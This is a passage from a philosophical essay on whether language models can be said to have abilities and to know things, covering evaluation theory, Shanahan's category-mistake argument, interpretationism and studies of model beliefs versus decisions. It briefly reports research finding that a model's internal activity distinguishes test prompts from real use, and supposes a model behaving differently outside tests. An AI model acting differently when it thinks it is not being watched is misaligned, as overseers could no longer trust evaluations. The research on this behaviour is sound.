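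Reliable success is necessary because a program that picks tokens at random could produce any correct answer once. Harding and Sharadin set no general threshold, since how often a model has to succeed depends on the capability. For a dangerous one, such as producing hate speech, a single case may be concerning. They would also hesitate to credit a model with an ability if it tried only a few of the tasks, even if it did well on those.

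Success alone isn't enough to show that someone can do a task, since a person may sort genuine Ming vases from forgeries only because the forgeries are in worse condition. The early language model BERT scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises, largely by accepting conclusions that shared enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote examples in which this shortcut gave the wrong answer, BERT did worse.

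### Memory, filters and perfect training

A model that has memorised the answers to a test will get full marks without doing what the test is meant to measure. GPT-4 had largely memorised a set of cause-and-effect questions that researchers were using to test causal reasoning. In Harding and Sharadin's view, such a model lacks the general ability. It would still have a specific ability in a setting where no new questions came up. Similarly, an auctioneer could safely employ an expert who had memorised every vase in the saleroom.

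Suppose a perfect filter blocks every harmful answer before a user sees it. The model and filter together can't produce harmful answers, but the model alone still can. The filter only stops the ability from showing, just as packing a glass keeps it from breaking but leaves it fragile. The two claims are about different subjects, so we can accept both without giving "can" two senses.

The hardest case is a model trained so well that no prompt ever gets it to attempt hate speech. If it tried, it might well succeed, but most of us would say that the training had removed the ability. Lehrer's bowl of sweets raises the same problem. Harding and Sharadin suggest borrowing the requirement that some suitable action be practically available, and they measure availability by the probability that the model will produce a text that counts as the action. The requirement leaves a gap in the human case,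 but this measure fills it for a bare model because the model's probabilities can be computed.

But this solution brings ability close to tendency, because probability measures how likely the model is to do something. If a low enough probability means that an action is unavailable, a model that is extremely unlikely to do something begins to count as unable to do it. The problem is less serious if we consider all the background conditions. Ordinary safety training often makes harmful answers unlikely only under ordinary prompts, and an unusual prompt can make them likely again, so the model still counts as able to produce them.

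Looking for the best background conditions can also make it unclear how much of a success is due to the model. If a prompt contains the answer, success doesn't show that the model can do the task, and the test for trying excludes this case because the model would only be repeating what it was given. A prompt that explains a complete method for solving the task is harder to classify. The model may pass the test for trying and succeed every time, but some of the credit seems to belong to whoever wrote the prompt. Harding and Sharadin hold that when the material around a model becomes complex enough, we should treat the combination as a new model. They don't say how complex it must be, and they regard the boundary as largely a matter of convention.

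### Competence and theories of capability

These cases rely on the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between *competence*, an underlying capacity, and *performance*, what someone does with it on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she doesn't understand the question's wording. Similarly, a bare model may be unable to answer in the required format even though it assigns the right continuation a higher probability than the alternatives. Comparisons with people can also be unfair if the people receive instructions and practice questions and the model receives neither.

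The distinction between competence and performance is easy to abuse, because one can excuse any failure as bad performance. A claim about competence needs support from some condition in which the model succeeds, or from evidence about its internal workings. Even a success may belong to a different system from the one the claim is about. According to van Duijn and colleagues, language models that failed to coordinate in the cooperative card game Hanabi played reasonably well once researchers added explicit steps for reasoning and checking. This shows what the model can do with those steps, but not that the model alone already had the ability.

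Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers can't infer a capability from a score without a theory of what the capability is. Most published evaluations just average the results, which fits the theory that an observed score is a true score plus random error. *Item response theory*, which underlies many adaptive exams for people, also accounts for differences between the questions. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is σ(θ − *b*), where θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and σ converts any number into a probability. If θ is 2, the probability is 50% for a question of difficulty 2 and about 88% for one of difficulty 0. Two models with the same number of correct answers can differ in estimated ability if one was given harder questions.

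Other theories divide a capability into skills. Calculating 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction, so a wrong answer may come from lacking either skill or from a slip. Jo and Wilson applied four theories to the answers of seven language models on eight tasks. One model was equally accurate on a task about word categories and a task about sarcasm, but its estimated ability under item response theory was higher on the first, where the questions were harder. Estimates of social reasoning also depended on the theory. One theory could explain the models' poor film recommendations only by weak social reasoning. Another also allowed for a lack of general knowledge, and the same models' social reasoning scores were markedly higher under it.

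All these theories come from the study of people, whose errors testers usually treat as random. Jo and Wilson argue that a language model's errors are often systematic, because its results shift with the wording of the question, the settings and the rest of the conversation. If one team writes a test with only one wording of each question, adding more questions in the same style won't cancel out the style's effect. They recommend that testers try many natural wordings and state which sources of variation they averaged over and which they held fixed.

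One worked analysis treats a model's capability as its average performance across natural wordings of a prompt. Harding and Sharadin instead look for the conditions in which each model does best, because a prompt that suits one model may hinder another. Both methods are reasonable, but the average is more useful for predicting what ordinary users will get, while the best result is more useful for finding out what a determined user could get.

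### Sixty-two, ninety-one and forty

Suppose Mira's college tests a language model on 100 written descriptions of faulty circuits. With the prompt "What is wrong with this circuit?", the model names the right fault in 62. With instructions to trace the current from the supply, one connection at a time, it gets 91 right. Over the next month, electricians type in descriptions of 100 circuits from their jobs, and the model names the right fault in 40.

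The first result supports "It was able to find 62 of the faults", which reports what happened. It also supports "It can find most faults like these when asked plainly", provided it wasn't guessing or remembering. It doesn't support "It can't find the other 38". With the longer prompt it found 91, and since it had solved only 62 circuits before, at least 29 of the 91 must be on circuits where it had failed.

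The second result is the best evidence of a general ability. Before accepting it, the college should move the fault in some circuits to see whether the answer changes, and reword other descriptions to see whether it stays the same. The college should also check that the descriptions weren't in the model's training data. If the model passes, "It can find faults in circuits like these" is true, as long as 91 out of 100 is reliable enough for the purpose. That may be enough for suggesting where to look first, but not for deciding that a wire is safe to touch.

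The third result supports a claim about specific ability, namely that the model, as the electricians now use it, can't be relied on to find faults. We can't tell from the number alone why it fails. Perhaps it attempted a diagnosis in only 44 cases, got 40 of them right, and gave general safety advice in the rest. Its success rate when it tried would then be about 91%, the same as with the better prompt. Or it may have attempted all 100 and got 60 wrong, perhaps because the real circuits were harder or the electricians left out details that anybody would need. The model might even respond differently because it is no longer in a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that one model's internal activity distinguishes test prompts from real users' prompts.

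Averaging the three numbers would be pointless, since the 40 comes from different circuits and two prompts are hardly a fair sample of the ways people might ask. The college also doesn't have to choose one number as the model's true ability, because "It can find these faults" and "It can't find them the way we use it" are both true. "Can" has the same meaning in each. In the first, we consider what the model's training makes possible under some suitable prompt, and in the second, we also hold fixed the prompts that people actually type.

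Harding and Sharadin separate claims about what people can do with the model from claims about the model itself. An electrician who has learned the longer prompt may be able to find faults that a colleague can't find with the same model.

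## Whether it is a category mistake to say that a language model knows

Few people object to saying that a language model *can* find the fault in a circuit, but many object to saying that it *knows* where the fault is. Some think the claim is false, and others think it is a category mistake, like calling the number two blue. If the second group is right, no test score could be evidence that a model knows something.

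### Bob and BOT

The charge became well known through *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), which the computer scientist Murray Shanahan wrote just as ChatGPT was appearing. In his example, Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it's Burundi. Bob is often wrong about such things, so she asks BOT, an imaginary question-answering system built on a language model, and gets the same answer. Alice might then say that Bob and BOT both knew. Shanahan asks whether "know" has the same sense for both.

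Bob understands that the question comes from Alice, and he answers to tell her what she wants to find out. If he has doubts, he can look at a map or ask somebody. BOT is built on a language model, which by itself only continues text, so the system places a hidden introduction before Alice's question. The introduction describes a conversation between a user and a knowledgeable assistant and gives a few sample questions with answers. The model then produces a likely continuation of the whole text, in this case that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

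We might say that the bare model "knows" which words usually follow which. But knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda, and Shanahan calls confusing the two a profound category mistake. He points out that a model can also predict that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", though "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state a fact that anyone could know.

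By contrast, he finds no category error in the idea that a whole system has beliefs. But he thinks a simple system like BOT has none, because it can't use "true" and "false" in all the ways we do. BOT can't compare its sentences with the world or settle a disagreement by going to look.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan says that his point in the earlier paper was about how to use words. He rejects the view, which many readers took from it, that a chatbot can't have beliefs because it is *just* a next-token predictor. He wrote "BOT doesn't really have beliefs" as shorthand for the claim that we shouldn't always say "believes" of BOT where we would say it of a person who gave the same answer. He thinks the word is most naturally used of someone who, for example, wonders whether a pot is full of water, walks over, looks in and reports back. A simple chatbot can't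 do that, but the need for caution gradually lessens as systems take in images, fetch web pages, run programs or control a robot.

Many current systems do several of these things. A system may assume that a file contains a certain setting, because such files usually do, then open the file, find no such setting and correct itself. This is a small version of the scene with the pot, so Shanahan's conclusion about BOT doesn't automatically apply to such a system. The system still differs from Alice, however. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) notes that current models lack bodies and don't keep learning once they are in use. Unless the system saves a note, its correction may not outlast the conversation.

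If we can move step by step towards a proper use of "believes", then saying that BOT believes something is unlike saying that the number two is blue, because nothing could bring the number two any closer to being blue.

### What kind of mistake it would be

The passage about Burundi contrasts two things one might know, a fact about words and a fact about Africa. People can also know one without the other. A student who has seen a stolen answer sheet may know that the answer to question 7 is C without knowing what question 7 is about. We don't need a second sense or logical type of "knows" to describe her. The contrast is clear because "knows" means the same both times and only the part after "that" changes. Shanahan is right that confusing the two facts would be a mistake, but it would be a mistake about *what* the model knows, rather than a category mistake in Ryle's sense.

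The nursery rhyme example doesn't show that it is a category mistake to say that a language model knows something. "She knows that twinkle twinkle little" is ungrammatical, whereas category mistakes are probably grammatical. The example does show that one can predict a word without knowing any corresponding fact. But Alice can also complete the rhyme, and she still knows where Burundi is.

We can conclude that the model doesn't know the fact only if we also assume that predicting words is *all* it does. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, compare this assumption to saying that a hundred-dollar bill has no value because it is just dyed linen and cotton. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the inference the *redescription fallacy*. It treats a model's original training goal as a complete description of what the trained model does, and it ignores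 later training for other goals.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) say that an argument of this kind can succeed only if the explanation in terms of word prediction competes with the explanation in terms of beliefs and is better than it. Usually the two don't obviously compete. We can explain why Bob said "Burundi" by describing his neurons, but most people don't conclude that he has no beliefs. Nor is the word-prediction explanation clearly better, since "It predicted the next token" fits any answer and so doesn't help us to expect one answer rather than another. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the two can sometimes compete. If a model trained on people's descriptions of their feelings produces similar descriptions, the training may fully explain the output, and we don't need to suppose that the model feels anything.

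A model may also need to represent what a text is about to predict it well. Millière and Buckner describe experiments on a small network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers could read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they changed the activity that represented one square, the network's next move changed to one that would be legal on the altered board. Later work suggested that the network relies on many separate rules of thumb rather than one consistent picture of the game. Even so, it predicted moves partly by tracking a board it had never received as input. Experiments can test whether a language model does something similar for the map of Africa.

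Shanahan anticipated this reply. He argued that no mechanism a bare model develops can be sensitive to truth, because the model has no access to anything outside the text. This argument is stronger than the one about Burundi, but "no access" seems overstated. What people wrote about Burundi depended partly on where it is, so the facts shaped the text the model was trained on. Most of us also know where Burundi is only from what other people wrote or drew, although we could check and a bare model can't. If that difference is decisive, "The model knows" is false because the model fails to meet a condition for knowledge, but the sentence still makes sense.

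A bare model might also be the wrong type of subject. Strictly speaking, it is a mathematical function, and it is odd to say either that a function believes something about Burundi or that it doesn't, as is typical of category mistakes. But a function could in principle describe Bob's brain too, and that function wouldn't know any geography, although Bob might. People who say "ChatGPT knows" are normally talking about a working system, so the point about functions is correct but doesn't show that they are wrong.

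### Brains, maps and guide dogs

In an older version of the charge, the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argued in 2003 that neuroscientists talk nonsense when they write that the brain believes, decides or interprets, because only a whole person or animal does such things. Similarly, a clock tells the time but its spring doesn't, even though the clock would stop without it. Bennett and Hacker called this mistake the *mereological fallacy*, from the term for the study of parts and wholes. In their view, saying that a brain doesn't know something makes no more sense than saying that it does.

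If the bare model is like the brain and the system is like the person, this supports Shanahan's distinction between them. But the comparison is imperfect, because a person has a body, senses and a life that a brain lacks, while a simple chatbot adds only a short program that passes text back and forth. If it is nonsense to say that the model knows something, it would be surprising if adding so little made it sensible to say so of the system. Bennett and Hacker took their standard from Wittgenstein's remark that we say such things only of human beings and what behaves like them. That standard depends on how much the system's behaviour resembles ours, and the program adds little to the resemblance.

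The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that it can be useful to ascribe simplified versions of beliefs and decisions to parts of a brain. We also describe many wholes and their parts with the same word, as when we say that a strong man has strong arms. So it isn't generally true that only the whole can have a property, and Bennett and Hacker have to show that it's true of knowing.

Goddu, Noë and Thompson apply a similar objection to language models in *LLMs don't know anything*. They write that a map doesn't know the way home and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic. Maps and abacuses aren't ignorant or stupid either, because they are tools, and the people who make and use them have the knowledge. In their view, language models are also tools, which perform our tasks and have no tasks of their own.

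But something can serve our purposes and still know things. People breed and train guide dogs to perform a human task, and a guide dog may well know the way home. A map does nothing on its own, but a dog does, and so does a system that opens files and corrects itself. Goddu and colleagues would answer that the dog has needs and goals of its own. This difference may be important, but they would still have to show that knowing where Burundi is requires having needs.

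They also argue that prediction isn't enough for understanding causes. Someone who repeatedly sees green, yellow and red light on a wall can learn to predict the next colour without any idea that the light comes from a traffic signal outside or what would make it stop. They think people learn about causes by acting on things and seeing what happens. Their argument gives good reason to doubt that someone who only watches will understand traffic signals. But it concerns what the watcher has learned, so it could at most show that a claim to knowledge is false, not that it is a category mistake. It is also weaker when applied to a system that changes a line in a program, runs it again and compares the results.

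### The literal reading

Cappelen and Dever hold that "ChatGPT knows that Paris is the capital of France" is literally true, with "knows" in its ordinary sense. They start by observing that ChatGPT understands and answers our questions. They then argue that if something can be relied on to give the right answers to many different questions about a subject, it has some knowledge of that subject, and that whatever knows something also believes it. Similar steps lead them to attribute intentions, goals and plans to ChatGPT. They present each step as a reasonable inference, not as true by definition. The surveys about Kate the examinee showed that the step from knowledge to belief is open to dispute, but the case for knowledge doesn't depend on it.

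They use several linguistic tests to show that we aren't speaking loosely when we say that a chatbot answered a question. Someone who says "My phone thinks we're in the car park" will usually back down if you ask whether it really thinks so. But if you ask someone whether Claude, another chatbot, really answered her question, she will say yes and tell you the answer. Words like "exactly" and "roughly" tighten or relax loose talk, as in "Dinner will be ready in roughly an hour". But "Claude roughly answered my question" can only mean that the answer was slightly off the point. And if "answered" changed its sense halfway through "Simon answered our question, and so did Claude", the sentence should sound like a joke, but it doesn't.

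They also argue that we are not pretending. Children who use leaves as teacups know they are pretending, get tired of it and can decide that a leaf is now a plate. People who use chatbots don't think they are pretending, never need a rest from it and can't choose to treat "Madrid is the capital of Spain" as a question about films.

These tests work well for "answered", but they would also work for "The leaflet answered my question, and so did the pharmacist", from which nobody infers that the leaflet knows anything. Unlike a leaflet, an encyclopedia can answer a variety of questions, yet Shanahan treats "Wikipedia knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda" as a figure of speech. Cappelen and Dever must therefore mean something by "answers" that excludes encyclopedias, and the tests don't show that people mean this when they say that Claude answered. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic)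 Language* (2026) discusses a doctor who accidentally says something they don't mean. Words can be meaningful without expressing the speaker's belief, so a meaningful answer doesn't by itself prove that there is a belief behind it.

A statement can be literal and still be false. A child who says that the moon is following the car means it literally, and won't take it back when asked whether it really is. The tests therefore support the view that "knows" keeps its ordinary sense when people apply it to chatbots, but they don't show whether it is true of them.

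The philosopher Carrie Figdor defends the more general view that biologists speak literally when they say that fruit flies decide or that plants communicate. One of her reasons is that the same mathematical model, in which evidence builds up to a threshold, fits the timing of choices by both people and flies. If scientists find the same process in both, "decide" can refer to that process in both. But the same kind of equation also describes a particle drifting in a liquid, which doesn't decide anything, so we need a reason to think that the equation captures what matters about deciding. There is also no accepted equation for knowing that we could test on Bob and BOT.

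Critics of the literal reading often point to models' strange mistakes. Grzankowski and colleagues compare such models to a student who does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other people's. Her tutor would rightly suspect that she had memorised the questions. In a well-known riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the mother was the parent who had died.

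Grzankowski and colleagues reply that people make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "Two", although they know that it was Noah's ark. We don't conclude that they know nothing about the story, so an isolated mistake doesn't rule out knowledge. But frequent enough mistakes are evidence against it, as they are in the student's case.

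### The intentional stance

Dennett's theory leads to a different defence of "BOT knows". To take the *intentional stance* towards something is to predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. If we suppose that a chess program wants to win and sees that we are threatening its queen, we can expect it to move the queen, even if we have never read its code. Shanahan treats such talk about machines as a convenient shorthand. Dennett went further and held that if the intentional stance predicts something's behaviour reliably and in enough detail, nothing more is needed for it to have beliefs. Philosophers call this kind of view *interpretationism*.

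AI researchers have found this definition practical. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts it because we can't describe a system as deceiving someone without ascribing mental states to it. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have used interpretationism to ask what ChatGPT wants. Millière and Buckner describe a related argument by Lederman and Kyle Mahowald. A model can draw a picture out of typed characters and make up names for the picture's parts. It can't have inherited their meanings from its training text, since nobody had used those names for those parts before. One explanation is that the model intends each name to stand for a certain part. If ascribing such intentions is the best way to make sense of the model's behaviour, an interpretationist will say it has them.

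The theory may count too many things as believers. Grzankowski and colleagues note that an undemanding version of it would include chess computers. Another difficulty is that a language model's apparent beliefs change easily. If a user describes a situation, the model may treat the description as an instruction to play a part. Asked to speak as a medieval astronomer, it may explain that the sun goes round the earth and reason from that for several pages. An interpretationist can say that the model has a lasting belief about the sun and is only acting, but must then show that this interpretation predicts more of its behaviour than the alternative. This may be easier for newer models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that ascribing beliefs to highly capable models predicts their behaviour well, though it was less useful for early ones.

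A critic can accept all these predictions and still deny that the system believes anything, arguing that predictive success is only evidence of belief. Dennett would reply that the critic must explain what more belief requires.

### Replacing or redefining the word

Chalmers has proposed avoiding this argument with a new term. A system has a *quasi-belief* if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, whether or not it really believes anything. Researchers who disagree about Dennett's theory could then agree that BOT quasi-believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda. According to Millière and Buckner, Chalmers has also suggested looking inside models for "generalized propositional attitudes", states that resemble beliefs and desires but needn't share every feature of human ones.

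The drawback is that the original question returns when someone asks whether quasi-belief is enough for belief. Grzankowski and colleagues face the same problem with their own substitute, *F-belief*, named after the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A system has an F-belief that Burundi is south of Rwanda if it has an internal state with that content that plays the usual causal role of a belief, such as combining with desires to produce actions. They consider the objection that this makes their view trivial, because any system that meets their stipulated definition of F-belief has F-beliefs. They answer that F-belief is a real, simple kind of mental state rather than an arbitrary collection of conditions, even if human belief involves more. This is a substantial claim, and if it is true, "belief" might be a general word that covers both kinds, as "uncle" covers both sorts of uncle.

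Other researchers keep the word "knows" and give it a technical sense. In 2019, a group led by Fabio Petroni counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly filled the blank in a sentence like "The capital of Germany is __". This makes knowledge easy to measure, but a model may fill that blank with "Berlin" and then name Hamburg when the wording changes. We wouldn't say that a person who did this knew the capital of Germany. Readers who see only "knows" in a paper's title may expect the model to be as consistent as a person.

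In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) instead credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", which they define by a set of abilities, and ask how it relates to the "worldly knowledge" that people have. The label makes it explicit that they are crediting models with a restricted kind of knowledge. Goddu and colleagues object that psychologists already use "instrumental knowledge" for what an animal learns about the results of its own actions, which they think prediction can't provide. They are right that the label is likely to confuse psychologists, but Yildirim and Paul could answer this objection by choosing a different label.

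The last option is to treat "The model knows" as a figure of speech. This explains why engineers can talk this way about watches and mail servers without believing anything strange. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for caution. It discusses an argument that a model's words are about the world because the model uses a link between its internal states and the world to produce them. The paper points out that even if this is so, it doesn't follow that the model uses the link intentionally or has a mind. But the figurative reading is hard to reconcile with how people respond when challenged. Alice is serious when she says that BOT knew. We can tell her that she is mistaken, or advise her to mean it less seriously, but neither describes what she already means.

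### Five definitions and a platypus

Whether Alice is mistaken depends on what knowing requires. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, took five definitions from philosophy and restated each as a condition on a language model. They counted a model as believing a statement if it is much more confident in that statement than in the alternatives. They also asked 105 people, about half philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, to rate their agreement with the definitions from 1 to 5. In the table, 4 and 5 count as agreement and 1 and 2 as disagreement.

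| Knowledge is | Condition on the model | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | The statement is true, and the model believes it, believes everything that follows from it and believes nothing that conflicts with it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | The statement is true, the model believes it, and researchers can find a justification, such as a sound chain of reasoning | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
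| Something basic that we can't define | The statement is in the model's store of knowledge | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| True belief that comes from intellectual virtue | The statement is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Belief that leads to correct predictions | The model probably believes the statement and the relevant things that follow from it, and these are true | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

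To illustrate the differences, Fierro and colleagues asked a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. The last two answers imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so under the first definition the model doesn't know that they are. It does know this under the second, because when asked to explain step by step, it described the features of mammals correctly and noted that platypuses don't have all of them. It also knows this under the last definition, because its answer that mammals don't lay eggs is true of most of them.

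Taken strictly, the first definition implies that people know almost nothing, so a model's failure to meet it doesn't distinguish the model from us. A zoologist might also say that mammals don't lay eggs, just as people say "Dogs have four legs", without denying that there are exceptions. And nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. Someone who accepts the basic rules of arithmetic doesn't thereby believe every theorem.

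Philosophers offered these five definitions as competing accounts of what "know" requires, so it would also be a mistake to conclude that the word has five senses. A philosopher who thinks knowledge needs justification and one who thinks true belief is enough disagree about the same thing, as two doctors may disagree about what it takes to have a certain disease.

The survey also asked directly whether language models know anything. Of the philosophers, 54% said that they don't at present and 11% said that they do. Of the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. When asked whether language models could know *in theory*, 33% of the philosophers said no and 24% said yes. So at least a fifth of the philosophers rejected the claim about present models without saying that knowledge was impossible for them. They can't have been treating the claim as a category mistake, because improving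 a model wouldn't correct one. Even the 33% may have had other reasons for saying no. The sample was small and the answers are about models from 2024 or earlier, so the difference between the two questions is more informative now than the exact percentages.

### Banning the word

In 2011 Chalmers described a way to find out whether a dispute is only about words. The parties try to state their disagreement without the disputed word. If they can't find any sentence they still disagree about, the dispute was probably verbal. In the dispute over whether a language model knows things, the parties have to avoid "believes" and "understands" as well as "knows", or they will continue the same argument using those words.

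Much of Shanahan's disagreement with Cappelen and Dever then disappears. They can agree about how BOT produces its answers, how often the answers are right and what BOT can't check. Shanahan says in a footnote that when he asks whether something "really" has a property, he is asking whether we would still want to use the word after learning more about the thing. Without the word, he can still say that calling BOT knowledgeable will mislead people about how it works, and Cappelen and Dever can still say that we miss useful explanations if we avoid talking that way. Evidence could count for or against both claims, because they are about the effects of a way of speaking.

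Bennett and Hacker's objection largely vanishes too, since they disputed only how neuroscientists described the results of experiments on the brain. They would say that the description still matters, because scientists who describe their results badly go on to ask confused questions.

Goddu and colleagues can still say more without the banned words. They can predict that a system trained only to continue text won't work out what would change a sequence of events, however well it predicts the next event, and researchers can test this. Researchers can also test whether BOT still gets Burundi right when someone asks which country is *north* of it, or wants a route from Rwanda to Tanzania that avoids it, and whether one internal state is responsible for all these answers. *Six misconceptions about large language models* similarly recommends asking which tasks a model can reliably perform and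 what kind of agency people assume when they describe it, instead of whether it has a mind.

Chalmers allowed that some concepts may be so basic that we can't restate a real disagreement about them in other terms. Anyone who accepts the third definition in the table could say this about knowledge. But they would then have to explain what they and their opponents disagree about in BOT's case, when both sides expect the same answers from it, find the same states inside it and would give Alice the same advice about when to check a map.

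## What language models say when asked and what they do

Suppose a language model tells a doctor that a patient is 60% likely to have kidney disease, and the doctor then asks whether to order a test. If the model's recommendations regularly fit its estimates, a single state, which we might call a belief, could explain both. Otherwise, the model is in a position like Mira's, and we have to decide what its correct answers showed.

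### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), the economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder test whether one belief can predict both what a model says when asked and what it does. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a patient's details from a US health survey, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown is whether a certain player is one. In the third, it reads a description of a social science experiment, and the unknown is which of two groups had the higher average result.

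Each model gave 16 outputs for every case. Three were estimates of how likely the unknown was, given as a number, as a choice between "very unlikely" and "very likely", and as a choice among ranges. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient, and the remaining 12 formed four sets of three equivalent decisions. In one set, the model is told to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%, told that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as testing a healthy one, or offered a bet that gains two points if the patient is sick and loses one if not. Anyone who only wants the best average result should say yes to all three whenever the probability is above a third.

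Smolin and Wilder then fitted one hidden number *z* to each case, between 0 and 1, and interpreted it as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

logit P(yes) = α + β · logit(*z*)

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). Every decision has its own α and β, and β must be positive so that a higher degree of belief makes "yes" more likely. In other words, we get the odds of "yes" by raising the odds of *z* to the power β and multiplying the result by e^α.

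As an invented example for the bet, let α be 1.39, so that e^α is 4, and let β be 2. If *z* is 0.5, its odds are 1, and the odds of accepting the bet are 4 × 1² = 4, which is a probability of 80%. If *z* is 0.2, its odds are 1/4, and the odds of accepting are 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4, or 20%. The model is equally likely to accept or decline when *z* is 1/3, which is where it should switch under the terms of the bet. A higher β with the same switching point would make the switch sharper. If β were 10, a model with *z* at 0.5 would accept about 1,024 times for every time it declined.

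To test the formula, the researchers held back a fifth of the cases. For each one, they estimated *z* from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also estimated *z* from the decisions to predict the answers. They measured how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, which would happen half the time by chance. The rate was between about 0.8 and 0.95 for highly capable models and much lower for weaker ones. Giving each case a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions. For the most capable models, the predictions also worked well on a domain, or a way of wording the decision, that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula.

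Weaker models were also more sensitive to wording. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept the bet than to make the equivalent decision about screening. People do this too, and it can be reasonable for someone who dislikes risk. The weaker models' decisions still tended to follow the hidden number, but they switched at different points from those set in the instructions. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models.

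The result makes "The model thinks this patient is probably ill" a useful thing to say about a capable model, because we can use it to predict both what the model will answer and what it will recommend, without giving "thinks" a different sense for each. The result doesn't show that the model is right about the patient, since a model can be consistently wrong. It also doesn't show that fitting this pattern is all there is to believing something, unless we already accept interpretationism.

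It also does not show where the belief is. The 16 outputs came from separate conversations, so the model may have formed a similar opinion 16 times instead of keeping one. In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models write several pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. So the opinion seems to come partly from training and partly from the text the model has just written.

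Every prompt made consistency easier by asking the model to reason before answering, and some also stated the decision rule, such as screening at 33.3% or above. With the rule stated, a model could write down an estimate, compare it with 33.3% and choose. Mira's position was different, because the foreman neither read out the rule nor asked her to think aloud before she opened the socket.

### When a text counts as an action

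Each "decision" in the study was a choice between option A and option B, and no patient had a test as a result, so the study compares answers with other answers. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that language models have no clear line between acting and communicating, at least in ordinary conversation. The best evidence that a person doesn't believe what she says is that she acts against it. But if a chatbot later contradicts itself, we have only two statements, and it isn't obvious which to treat as its real opinion.

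Geach pointed out that we can't infer what someone believes from their behaviour without knowing what they want. This is a more serious problem for language models than for animals. We can make a good guess about what an animal wants, because most animals seek food and avoid danger, but we know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything.

When a language model that uses tools writes a command to delete a file, the code around the model, which van Duijn and colleagues call the *harness*, runs the command and deletes the file. The same command would delete nothing if the model wrote it in answer to a quiz question, so whether it is an action depends on the program that receives it.

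A foreman can act by speaking, as when he says "You're fired," but he can also lock the gate, and we can compare his words with that physical act. A language model's statements and actions are both text, so we have to compare one text with another and ask which had consequences. Tests and practice still differ in purpose, and by that standard Smolin and Wilder compared two kinds of test. To study practice, researchers would have to record what a system does while it works for its users, then separately ask it about the same facts.

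When a model's actions don't match its answers, "knows" might have one sense for each. Alternatively, the state we are ascribing might be only partly present, so that it appears under some conditions and not others, or it might be fully present but fail to guide what the model does. Experiments on the model can help distinguish the last two explanations, but they can't show that "knows" has two senses, because a word's senses depend on the people who use it. To show that, we would need evidence that well-informed speakers can say "It knows this and it doesn't" without contradicting themselves or leaving something out. We have less reason to look for a second sense if a fact about the model already explains the mismatch.

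### Walking into a wall

A game with a map makes the comparison easier, because the researchers know which moves are good. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 200 runs of such a game by one small model, gpt-oss-20b, with 3,194 decisions. The model has to pick up a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. On each turn it gets the whole map as text characters, writes out some reasoning and then chooses left, right, up or down. The researchers also made it choose before any reasoning, to see what difference the reasoning made.

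They measured *regret*, which is how much worse a move is than the best possible one, and split it into two parts. For example, suppose Tomas thinks there is a 60% chance that the left-hand switch controls the kitchen and a 40% chance that the right-hand one does. He gets 10 points for choosing the correct switch and none for choosing the other. If he knew which was correct, he could be sure of 10 points. Given his current beliefs, his best choice is the left-hand switch, which earns him 6 points on average. The missing information is therefore worth 4 points.

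If Tomas turns off the right-hand switch instead, he can expect only 4 points, so he loses another 2 by acting against his own belief. Those 2 points are the *belief-action gap*. Together with the 4 points he loses because of missing information, they make up his total regret of 6.

| Average over all 3,194 decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
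| Value of missing information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |

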